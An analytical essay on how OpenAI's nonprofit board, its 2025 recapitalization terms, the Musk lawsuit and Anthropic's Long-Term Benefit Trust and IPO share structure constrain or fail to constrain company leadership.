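The board may have failed because employees with valuable shares and an investor that supplies the computing power will defeat any board that threatens their interests. If so, a board like OpenAI's can't be relied on in a crisis. It may instead have failed because these directors acted in secret, prepared badly and never explained themselves, in which case a more capable board could succeed.

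The board's failure is weak evidence about whether staff and capital always win or whether preparation matters, because both explanations predict that a badly prepared board would fail. Suppose a reader gives the two explanations equal odds beforehand, and thinks a badly prepared board might fail 95% of the time under the first and 80% under the second. Seeing this board fail should raise the probability of the first explanation only from 50% to about 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). These numbers are made up, but no plausible choice would make one failure decisive. A single case can prove that directors with full legal authority may be unable to make a dismissal hold, but not how often this would happen or whether the board's power had restrained managers in quieter years, when nobody saw it used.

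Several details of those five days support the charge of poor preparation. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without warning the people most affected or letting Altman answer their concerns. They believed they were easing a management problem and did not expect to destabilize the company. Sutskever had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way", and he later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. O'Brien and Hadero report that Taylor, who had no obvious reason to flatter his predecessors, said the directors had acted in good faith. A more experienced board would probably have checked the memo's claims and chosen a successor who wanted the job.

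The board could also have explained its decision to Microsoft. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement, and he called the board's handling of it "amateur city". On the Monday of the crisis, he had complained that changes were happening without Microsoft "being in the loop". He might have accepted the dismissal if he had heard good reasons for it, but he was also protecting a $10 billion investment, and an explanation would not have changed that.

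Murati's and Sutskever's behavior supports the explanation that the dismissal failed because of the threat that OpenAI would collapse. Murati had collected the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever had written it up and recommended dismissing him. Both already knew the board's reasons, yet both ended up pushing for Altman's return. A fuller public statement might therefore not have persuaded 700 employees who knew much less.

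Campbell's testimony also suggests that a good explanation might not have been enough. She worked on safety but still signed the employees' letter. According to a report on Sarkari Forms, she told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Microsoft's offer had given an employee who cared about safety a reason to oppose the more cautious board. She was one of hundreds who signed, though, and nobody has shown how many others did so for the same reason, out of loyalty to Altman, or to protect the value of their shares.

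The directors have been criticized for secrecy both before and after the vote. They had a reason for it beforehand. If they had consulted Microsoft or questioned a dozen employees, Altman might have found out and organized his defense before they could act. His influence made his removal hard to prepare as well as hard to carry out. After the vote, the directors no longer had this reason, but they still gave no examples to support their decision, perhaps to protect Murati and other sources or to avoid a lawsuit. Their silence let Altman's advisers make the public case for his return unanswered. Another board could avoid this mistake more easily than any other part of the failure.

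Whether a better-prepared board could have succeeded is untested. No AI company's board has documented its reasons, lined up a successor and published its evidence on the first day while facing an investor and a staff with a great deal to lose. Investors can force out a powerful founder, as they did in 2017 with Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, citing concerns about his ethics. But OpenAI's directors had to remove Altman against investors' wishes. Better evidence and a better announcement might have won over some employees and given the board a few more days, but Microsoft's subsidiary could still have employed everyone who left.

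## What regulators and courts left of OpenAI's nonprofit control

The nonprofit kept legal control of OpenAI after Altman's return in November 2023, but on December 27, 2024, OpenAI published a plan to end that control. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three outside advocates, points out that none of this charitable work had an explicit connection to AI safety.

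OpenAI could not settle this with its investors alone, because state officials supervise charities. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. In OpenAI's case those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review on October 9, 2024, after the first news of the plan. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

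Former employees and a coalition of advocacy groups urged the two attorneys general to stop the plan, and Not For Private Gain sent them an open letter in April 2025. On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Delaware credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general. OpenAI may also have wanted to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from that February that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit for this purpose. Nonprofit control would protect the people running OpenAI from a hostile bidder as well as protecting the mission from investors.

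### The terms of October 2025

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met their conditions, but they did not endorse it. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan".

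The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract that OpenAI signed, is the most detailed public version of the conditions. The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares called Class N. While it holds them, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or to sell itself or its material assets. It also needs written approval to create new shares that vote in elections of directors, with an exception for acquisitions.

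Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but it shares the power to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, which examined the company's certificate of incorporation, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

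This power would be hard to use at present. The Foundation held 26% of the equity when the structure took effect, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. If votes matched those percentages and the Foundation opposed a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it (66.7 ÷ 74), which is impossible without Microsoft. If sales of new stock reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, about 78% of the remaining votes would be enough. Stokel-Walker still put the Foundation's stake at 26% on November 19, 2026 (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

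The Foundation itself may be the bigger threat to the right, because its board can give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must notify California in writing at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction of the Class N rights or moving either headquarters out of the state. The notice must include all material facts, and OpenAI pays for any experts the state hires to examine the transaction. The attorney general can then go to court, but has no veto. Delaware must also receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

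The following table is based mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the abandoned plan and the result.

| Subject | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of the mission | Ahead of profit in all decisions | At best, balanced against shareholders' interests | The only consideration on safety and security; balanced against other interests elsewhere |
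| Nonprofit's control | Control over the management of the business | The ordinary powers of a minority shareholder | Appointment and removal of directors, approval of some major changes, and approval of safety decisions |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No mention | No separate right |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI | In the charter | No mention | In the charter, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
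| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, by 2023 reports, plus all profits above the investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19%, with no claim to profits above the caps | 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares; no claim to profits above the caps |
| State oversight | General supervision of the nonprofit and the business it managed | Almost none over the company | Supervision of the Foundation, a signed agreement, advance notice and regular meetings |

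For the strategy of later control, the most important loss is the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. In 2023, Altman told the US Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to them. Like the agreement DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained from Google, this right was meant for a time that might be years away. OpenAI gave it up before anyone could use it, and Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI. Not For Private Gain calls the change a "poignant loss", but accepts that the right would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ambition to go public. Public investors would be buying shares in a company whose most valuable product might never earn them anything.

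California had interests besides safety in these negotiations. The agreement opens with statements about the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters there. An official who wants a company to stay has a reason to avoid a fight that might drive it away. The state did get regular access in return. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.

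### The power to stop a release

On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any ...". This is much stricter than the usual duty in a public benefit corporation, which Anthropic's general counsel described as a flexibility and not a mandate. An OpenAI director who opposes a profitable release on safety grounds does not have to justify the cost to shareholders. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other matters where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

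Directors can still consider money in the decision if they think it affects the mission. OpenAI (2025) argued in a court filing that, by 2017, advancing its mission required more capital than donations could provide. A director who believes this could conclude that a long delay would harm the mission by discouraging investors, or that it would let a less careful competitor move ahead. The rule forbids directors to put profit first, but it cannot determine whether OpenAI's commercial success is good for humanity.

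The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. But the conditions do not expressly mention a power to stop OpenAI from training a model or using it internally, either of which could also be dangerous.

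California also required a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This right could be more useful than the power to halt a release, because managers who need approval before they act have to produce evidence that a model is safe. How much it adds depends on the committee's authority, which a board resolution of September 2024 defines. OpenAI had not published that resolution when Not For Private Gain asked for its release.

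Under OpenAI's usual procedure, management decides first. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee normally hears of a release only after that decision, it has to overrule the chief executive to block it, which is harder than withholding consent.

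The committee should at least be better informed than the board that dismissed Altman, because its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board and board committees, though he is not a director. He also receives all the information that the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else about safety that managers share with them. But the old board complained that managers had not told it enough, and Kolter's right to the same information as the directors does not solve that problem. Not For Private Gain questions whether part-time directors can oversee thousands of employees without their own full-time staff and expert consultants.

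OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026 and shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Managers can stop their own projects without the committee, so these decisions alone are not evidence that the committee's power works. They would be evidence only if the committee ordered them or managers made them because they expected such an order.

### The same directors on two boards

When the new structure took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. As company directors, they must balance the mission against shareholders' interests in most business decisions, but as Foundation directors, they must serve the mission alone and remove company directors who neglect it. If the company's board approved a reckless plan, the Foundation's main remedy would require most of its directors to vote to remove themselves from the company's board.

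The attorneys general tried to reduce this conflict. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, though the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers give it. A majority of the company's directors must be independent of management, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Within one year, the Foundation also had to have at least one director besides Kolter who served only on its own board.

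In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had been a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant. He can attend meetings of the company's board but has no vote. His appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition, which requires only two separate directors. California's agreement refers to a "current" director, which, if taken literally, would mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Christiano has the technical knowledge to question managers about safety, but two separate directors cannot outvote the rest of the board.

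Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's control would chiefly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Nobody outside the Foundation could easily replace them. In that case, the control that supporters value as a protection for the mission would entrench the directors it was supposed to restrain.

Stopping a release could also cost the Foundation money. If the committee stopped one and the company lost 5% of its value, the Foundation's $130 billion stake would lose $6.5 billion. The rule against considering other interests doesn't fully remove this pressure, because the Foundation uses its wealth for charity. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical work to make society more resilient to AI. A director might sincerely believe that protecting this money serves the mission.

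The warrant adds to the pressure. It gives the Foundation an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year on average. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee toward speed. The old claim to profits above the investors' caps also rewarded commercial success, but it had no deadline.

OpenAI can reply that an oversight body needs money to be effective. A charity with large assets can hire its own experts and does not need the company's managers to approve its budget. The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute about what the Foundation needs. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes an OpenAI statement calling the Foundation "already one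 of the best resourced nonprofits ever". OpenAI also argued at trial that a nonprofit board still controls the company, according to PBS News.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. He overlooks that the nonprofit's board dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023. But the dismissal lasted only five days, so although the episode contradicts Weissman's wording, it supports his doubts about the board's real authority.

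Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, takes a view between these two. She told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but that directors who sit on both boards will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain similarly concludes that the Foundation's rights are much stronger than under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, but weaker than before that plan. OpenAI's claim of stronger control is therefore most accurate when the settlement is compared with that plan.

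The old rights were broader, but they did not prevent Altman's return. The settlement adds an outside enforcer that owns no shares in OpenAI and does not depend on its staff. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. But they would first have to find out, and the California agreement acknowledges that the attorney general relied "solely" on what OpenAI had told and promised his office. Both attorneys general are also elected, and a future one may be less interested in AI. The signed agreement is good evidence of the committee's powers, but not of its willingness to use them.

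### Who sought control in 2017 and 2018

Musk's lawsuit tested whether a donor could enforce OpenAI's original promises. He first sued in a California court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He and his company xAI eventually brought 26 claims. The most important one for later control was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated property for the donor's intended purpose. According to Bloomberg Government, Musk claimed that he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

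The case also corrected earlier figures for how much donors gave. OpenAI's October 2025 filing puts its charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, far less than the $1 billion its backers had pledged. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million, more than a quarter of that total. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was equal to about 23% of the total.

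The founders' messages are evidence against the view that Musk was simply defending the nonprofit from people who wanted a business. He sought to become chief executive in 2017, according to emails that Fortune (2025) described. He grew frustrated when two co-founders objected that he would have too much power as both chief executive and a major shareholder if OpenAI built AGI. In early 2018, according to International Business Times, he proposed taking control by acquiring a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or making OpenAI part of Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and he left the board that February.

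Judging by the record, the other founders were not consistent defenders of the nonprofit either. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, quotes a ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers on the assurances Musk received in late 2017 and early 2018, including one that Altman "remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure". The judge found that one interpretation of Brockman's private notes from the time would support Musk's claim of fraud, though the blog points out that the notes can also have more innocent meanings. OpenAI says it decided in 2018 to create a for-profit subsidiary.

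The founders' messages are better evidence of what they wanted than anything they said years later, because they wrote them before the lawsuit gave them a reason to shape the story. However, both sides chose which messages to emphasize, OpenAI disclosed the emails that embarrassed Musk, and large parts of OpenAI's account of 2017 are blacked out in the public filing. The founders all seem to have understood that control of OpenAI could be extremely valuable. They disagreed about who should have it, and the nonprofit's control survived 2018 partly because the other founders would not accept Musk in charge.

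### What the trial decided

Musk's first attempt to stop the restructuring failed in March 2025. The judge denied him an injunction because it was a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also saw evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. But she thought the public interest was serious enough to justify an early trial, and in January 2026 she allowed the charitable trust claim to go to a jury.

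OpenAI had argued that Musk had no right to bring the claim, for reasons that would apply to many other donors. He had given through two donor-advised funds and another charity that collected donations for OpenAI. A donor-advised fund is a charity that takes legal control of a gift and lets the donor recommend where it goes. OpenAI argued that Musk gave up his legal interest in the money in exchange for a tax deduction. It added that even a direct donor could not have sued, because a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust that the donor can enforce. If OpenAI is right, people who gave because they trusted its published mission must rely on the attorneys general to protect that mission. A donor who wants to be able to enforce it directly would have to attach specific conditions to the gift and keep some legal interest in it.

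The state settlement also removed one of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit, although California's agreement expressly leaves other lawsuits unaffected. In November 2024, he had urged the court to block the restructuring because the attorneys general had not approved it and might never do so. OpenAI (2026) reminded the court of this argument in April 2026, after both attorneys general had agreed not to object.

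On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims "as untimely", according to Fortune (2026). No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors, or whether that promise was legally binding.

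The reason for the verdict still matters to anyone counting on later control, because a donor who waits for a structure to fail before suing may be too late. Under the time limits, Musk's claims failed if the harm had occurred before certain dates between August 2021 and August 2022. He had known about the for-profit subsidiary since at least March 2019, when Altman sent him a draft of the announcement and he asked Altman to make it explicit that Musk had no financial interest in it. At that point the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and investors' returns had a cap, so a donor could reasonably have waited to see how the arrangement worked.

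Musk promised to appeal but had not yet filed a notice of appeal when Mondaq's Chinese-language legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reviewed the case in August 2026 or later. He had asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once while other parts of the case were still open. She had not entered one, but in July she had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. Musk's remaining claims concern competition, including whether OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft unlawfully shut out rivals such as xAI. Swift and Wilts (2026) noted in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that the judge was skeptical of these claims too. Even if he wins on them, the court would be ruling on harm to competitors, not on the nonprofit's duty to its mission.

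## The powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust on paper

Anthropic's seven co-founders had worked under OpenAI's nonprofit structure before they designed their own company's governance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's charter, according to Time. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in July 2023 that the founders had left OpenAI because they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the beginning. OpenAI declined to comment, so this is only one side's account of the split. At the time of the report, the founders were giving up control of their board to a group of experts who would gain little from the company's success.

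The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in Anthropic's 2021 investment papers. The committee would not elect its first director until 2023, and in the meantime the company had lawyers and law professors look for weaknesses in the design. The first investors therefore accepted a control right before its terms were final.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told all of them that it could not. This would reassure an investor, but it might not reassure someone who supported Anthropic because of the Trust, since a real check on management should be able to remove a chief executive even when investors object. Israel's answer was defensible at the time because the Trust did not yet elect most of the directors. Whether it still holds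 depends on the Trust's current powers.

### The design of 2023

In 2023 Anthropic created the Trust's Class T stock by amending its certificate of incorporation, the document that sets out the rights attached to a corporation's shares. It also gave its newer investors their own board seat. The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives a detailed account. It was written by Morley, a law professor at Yale, and Berger and Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, all of whom advised Anthropic on the design.

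Under the certificate, the last step, which would let the trustees choose most of the board, would come on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. This clause appears in the discussion of *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a 2024 post on LessWrong. The fundraising date was likely to come first. According to CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*, Amazon and Google agreed in September and October 2023 to invest up to $6 billion between them. Large investments would put Anthropic under more commercial pressure, but they would also give the trustees their majority sooner.

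Anthropic explained the delay by saying that young companies work best when few people have a say, and that the public would need more protection as the company's effects on society grew. The delay also gave Anthropic time to correct mistakes, but early supporters had to rely on a right that might not be complete until six years after the first investment round.

Anthropic expected the trustees to ensure that its leaders had incentives to test new models for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from theft by foreign states, even if a competitor reached the market first. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy.

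Anthropic must notify the trustees before major steps, but the notice can be short. In the 2024 version of the certificate, they get five calendar days' notice before the company sells or transfers stock carrying half or more of the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) adds that Anthropic must notify them before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. To act on the notice, the trustees would have to agree on an objection, persuade or replace directors and get the board to meet before the time ran out. If five days' notice arrived on a Thursday evening, two of those days would fall on a weekend.

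Outside the notice periods, the trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Morley and his co-authors describe this as a broad power, but the company can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or if the effort would clearly be unreasonable and far exceed the benefit. Some dangers may show up only in how a customer uses a model, and the first exception could keep the trustees from learning about them. The right is also most useful to trustees who already know what to ask for.

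Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who elect their successors. Because terms last only a year, three trustees could soon replace the other two if a simple majority is enough to elect trustees. The company's directors and chief executive may also influence who will judge them, because the trustees must consult them about appointments and consider their views, though the trustees do not have to follow those views.

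### Who can take the trustees to court

Anthropic's Trust is a "purpose trust", which Delaware allows to serve a goal instead of particular people. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue a trustee for neglecting them. In this case, according to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust agreement in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough.

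The LessWrong post's author worried that stockholders could use this clause to control the trustees. Someone independent of Anthropic told the author that such clauses were normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. The author found this encouraging but had not verified it.

Even if that is correct, the clause protects some interests better than others. Stockholders who think the trustees have been too strict have a financial reason to sue. Members of the public might think the trustees have ignored a danger, but Morley and his co-authors do not name them among those who can sue. The company could sue the trustees for being too lenient with it, but its managers would seldom want to.

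The trustees have a duty to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. One reader of the Morley account asked whether this obliges the trustees to see that the company makes money. Because they must balance these aims, a stockholder could also claim that they had struck the wrong balance. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.

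### The stockholders' override

The Trust's designers created three ways to change its powers. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees could also agree on one with the company's board, but only until they could elect most of the directors. After that, the board's agreement would mean little, because the trustees would have chosen most of its members. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

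*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* set off the public dispute over this last procedure. It argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had not published the trust agreement or the size of the majority required. If a few investors such as Amazon and Google held most of the votes, they might easily reach even a very high threshold. The writer did not claim to prove that the Trust was powerless, and thought some trustees would have refused to join if they had considered it a sham.

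The same writer then obtained the certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware. Under the certificate, an amendment that changes the Trust's rights needs the approval of at least 75% of the board and a vote of the stockholders. On a board of five, that means four directors, so once the trustees have elected three, at least two of those three would have to support the change. The writer concluded that the certificate protects the Trust well against changes to the certificate, but that the unpublished trust agreement might contain an easier way to weaken the Trust.

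Two years later, loops came to a similar view after reading the version Anthropic amended in September 2026. It contained no provision for other stockholders to override the Trust. Turning the Class T stock into ordinary stock would require the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes, so loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement.

That would leave an indirect route. If stockholders can change the trust agreement, they may be able to change who the trustees are or how the trustees vote. The new trustees could then give every consent that the certificate requires, so even strong protections for the Class T stock would be of little use. This is an inference, though, and a well-drafted trust agreement could close the route.

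The certificate also refers to a second private document, a Voting Agreement, and loops infers from the certificate's wording that the Trust is a party to it. Such an agreement could require the trustees to vote in a certain way, for example to elect a candidate acceptable to someone else, which would leave them less freedom than the certificate suggests.

Morley and his co-authors defend the override as a protection for stockholders against trustees who misuse an untested power. They point out that the required majority grows over time, as the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful. Unlike the critics, they had seen the private documents, and they openly describe the limits on the trustees' right to information. But they were defending their own design for a client. Wilson Sonsini was still among Anthropic's lawyers when Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to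 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2.

An override is defensible, since investors would hardly have accepted trustees whom nobody could ever correct. How hard it is to use depends on the exact majority required and on who holds the votes. A certificate is the best evidence of who may elect whom, because a court would enforce it, but it is much weaker evidence of the Trust's total power when that power depends on private agreements. Less than a month before the listing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed.

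### What the listing changed

In August 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic would give its co-founders extra votes to shield them from outside shareholders. The prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares, confirmed this in October. It divides the company's stock into five classes. The table is based on descriptions from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and the blogger thezvi.

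| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on limited matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors outside Class T | No |
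| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a fund for public benefit | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of the Class T directors | No |

Inside Founder LLC, each founder still at the company has one vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority directs the single Class F share, so four of the seven founders can control 50.1% of the general vote. The founders also own Class A shares, which bring their combined share of the general vote above 50.1%. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including certain stock options.

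The founders' majority does not depend on how much of the company they own. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus warns investors that new share issues will not dilute it. Investors therefore cannot outvote the founders by buying more shares. Because the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and could do so without losing any votes, they have less financial reason to put profit first than most controlling shareholders.

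Press accounts usually credit the Trust with four of the seven directors, called Class T directors, but it can choose only three of them on its own. According to an Associated Press report on the filing, carried by Boston 25 News, the Trust directly elects three directors and the other stockholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

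Parties to a commercial dispute sometimes choose arbitrators in a similar way, with each side picking one and both agreeing on a third. This keeps either side from choosing a majority of the panel. At Anthropic, the Trust can count on three of the seven board seats (43%) and needs a director accepted by the founders' committee to reach a majority. In early October, loops described four directors elected by the Trust without mentioning that the committee had to accept any of them, though the private Voting Agreement may already have required this. If it did not, the listing weakened the Trust.

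The founders' influence over that committee may depend partly on the Trust. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally requires independent directors to choose or recommend a company's board nominees. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect a majority of the board. The exemption allows Anthropic to put founders on the committee, which can withhold part of the Trust's majority.

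The new structure also changes who can use the override. According to thezvi, Amazon and Google will receive Class N shares, which have no general vote, so they could not outvote the trustees as critics had feared. The founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus. The Trust is therefore much better protected from outside investors than from the people who run the company.

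The exact vote required is less certain. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, recorded a threshold of 75% of the voting power for the period before November 2025. According to an automated check in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), meeting that threshold was only one of two routes, and the other required majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. The 75% also excluded the Trust's own stock and some non-voting shares. Anthropic had said the threshold would rise, and a figure of 85%, reported before the listing, is consistent with that.

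If the 85% threshold applied to all general votes after the listing, the founders' 50.1% could block any change they disliked. To pass a change they wanted, they would need another 34.9 points from the remaining 49.9, or about 70% of the Class A votes. If employees instead vote as a separate class, as thezvi's reading suggests they might, the founders may not need any public votes. The trustees would have much more protection in the first case than in the second, though the company could call the override a supermajority in either.

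The Trust should become stronger when the founders leave. The Class F and Class E shares will eventually expire, and thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that, but only long after the date when Anthropic expects AI to have changed the world beyond recognition. In 2023, Anthropic designed the Trust to become more powerful as the technology became more dangerous. If thezvi is right, the founders may still be able to outvote the Trust during the most dangerous years.

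A supporter who trusts the founders more than the trustees may prefer this arrangement. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and their votes make a hostile takeover very difficult. But if the founders have 50.1% of the votes, they do not need the Trust to protect them from investors, and the Trust adds most when the founders themselves make a mistake.

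### A dispute over the chief executive

To see how these powers would work together, suppose the trustees decide that Dario Amodei should no longer run Anthropic, and the founders object. Amodei is one of the three directors elected by the other stockholders, and the other two support him. This example assumes that the trustees act by majority and that the board decides by a majority of the directors present, Delaware's usual rule.

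The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. NDTV Profit points out that the prospectus gives them power only over directors, so they need four of the seven votes on the board. They can be fairly sure of three, because they elect three directors on their own and can replace any who refuses to vote against him. The founders cannot stop them, since the Class F share does not vote on these seats.

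The result then depends on the seventh director.

| Seventh director | Amodei attends and votes | Amodei stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the trustees | 4–3, he is dismissed | 4–2, he is dismissed |
| Supports the founders | 3–4, he stays | 3–3, he stays |
| Seat is empty | 3–3, he stays | 3–2, he is dismissed |

Amodei would keep his job if a vote to dismiss him were tied, because the motion needs a majority. He wouldn't need the chief executive's power to break ties. Under the certificate that loops read, that power doesn't apply where he has a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own job.

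The trustees also could not count on winning 3–2 if a seat were empty. Under Delaware's usual rule, a board can make decisions only if a majority of its seats are represented at the meeting, which means four directors at Anthropic. The founders' two remaining directors could therefore prevent a valid vote by staying away, because the trustees would have only three. Anthropic's bylaws could set a different number.

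If the trustees tried to replace a seventh director who sided with Amodei, the nominating committee could refuse its consent, and waiting for the director's term to end might not help. In Delaware, directors normally stay in office until someone validly replaces them, so a deadlock over the successor would keep the current director in place. The same rule would protect a seventh director who supported the trustees, because the founders could not replace that person without the trustees. The outcome of the dispute may therefore depend mostly on whom the two sides appointed together years earlier, when they were on good terms.

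If the seventh director supports the founders, the trustees lose the vote but keep some influence. Their three directors can question managers and put their objections on record. The trustees can also explain their concerns in public or resign, which might lower the stock price and attract regulators' interest. But they would have no further legal way to remove Amodei unless the committee changed its mind. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the directors.

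If the seventh director supports the trustees, Amodei loses his job as chief executive by four votes to three. He would stay on the board and attend its meetings with his successor, because the founders' votes put him there and the trustees cannot remove him. OpenAI's board, by contrast, removed Altman as a director on the same day it dismissed him as chief executive. Amodei would also keep his vote in Founder LLC for as long as he counts as a continuing founder.

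The founders could then replace the other two directors they had elected, but the four who dismissed Amodei would still be a majority. The founders would do better to try to reduce the Trust's powers. Amending the certificate would be difficult, because Delaware law requires the board to propose an amendment before stockholders vote, and those four directors could refuse. The 75% rule, if still in force, would require six of the seven directors to agree. The founders would therefore probably try to change the trust agreement instead, with the employees' help if thezvi is right.

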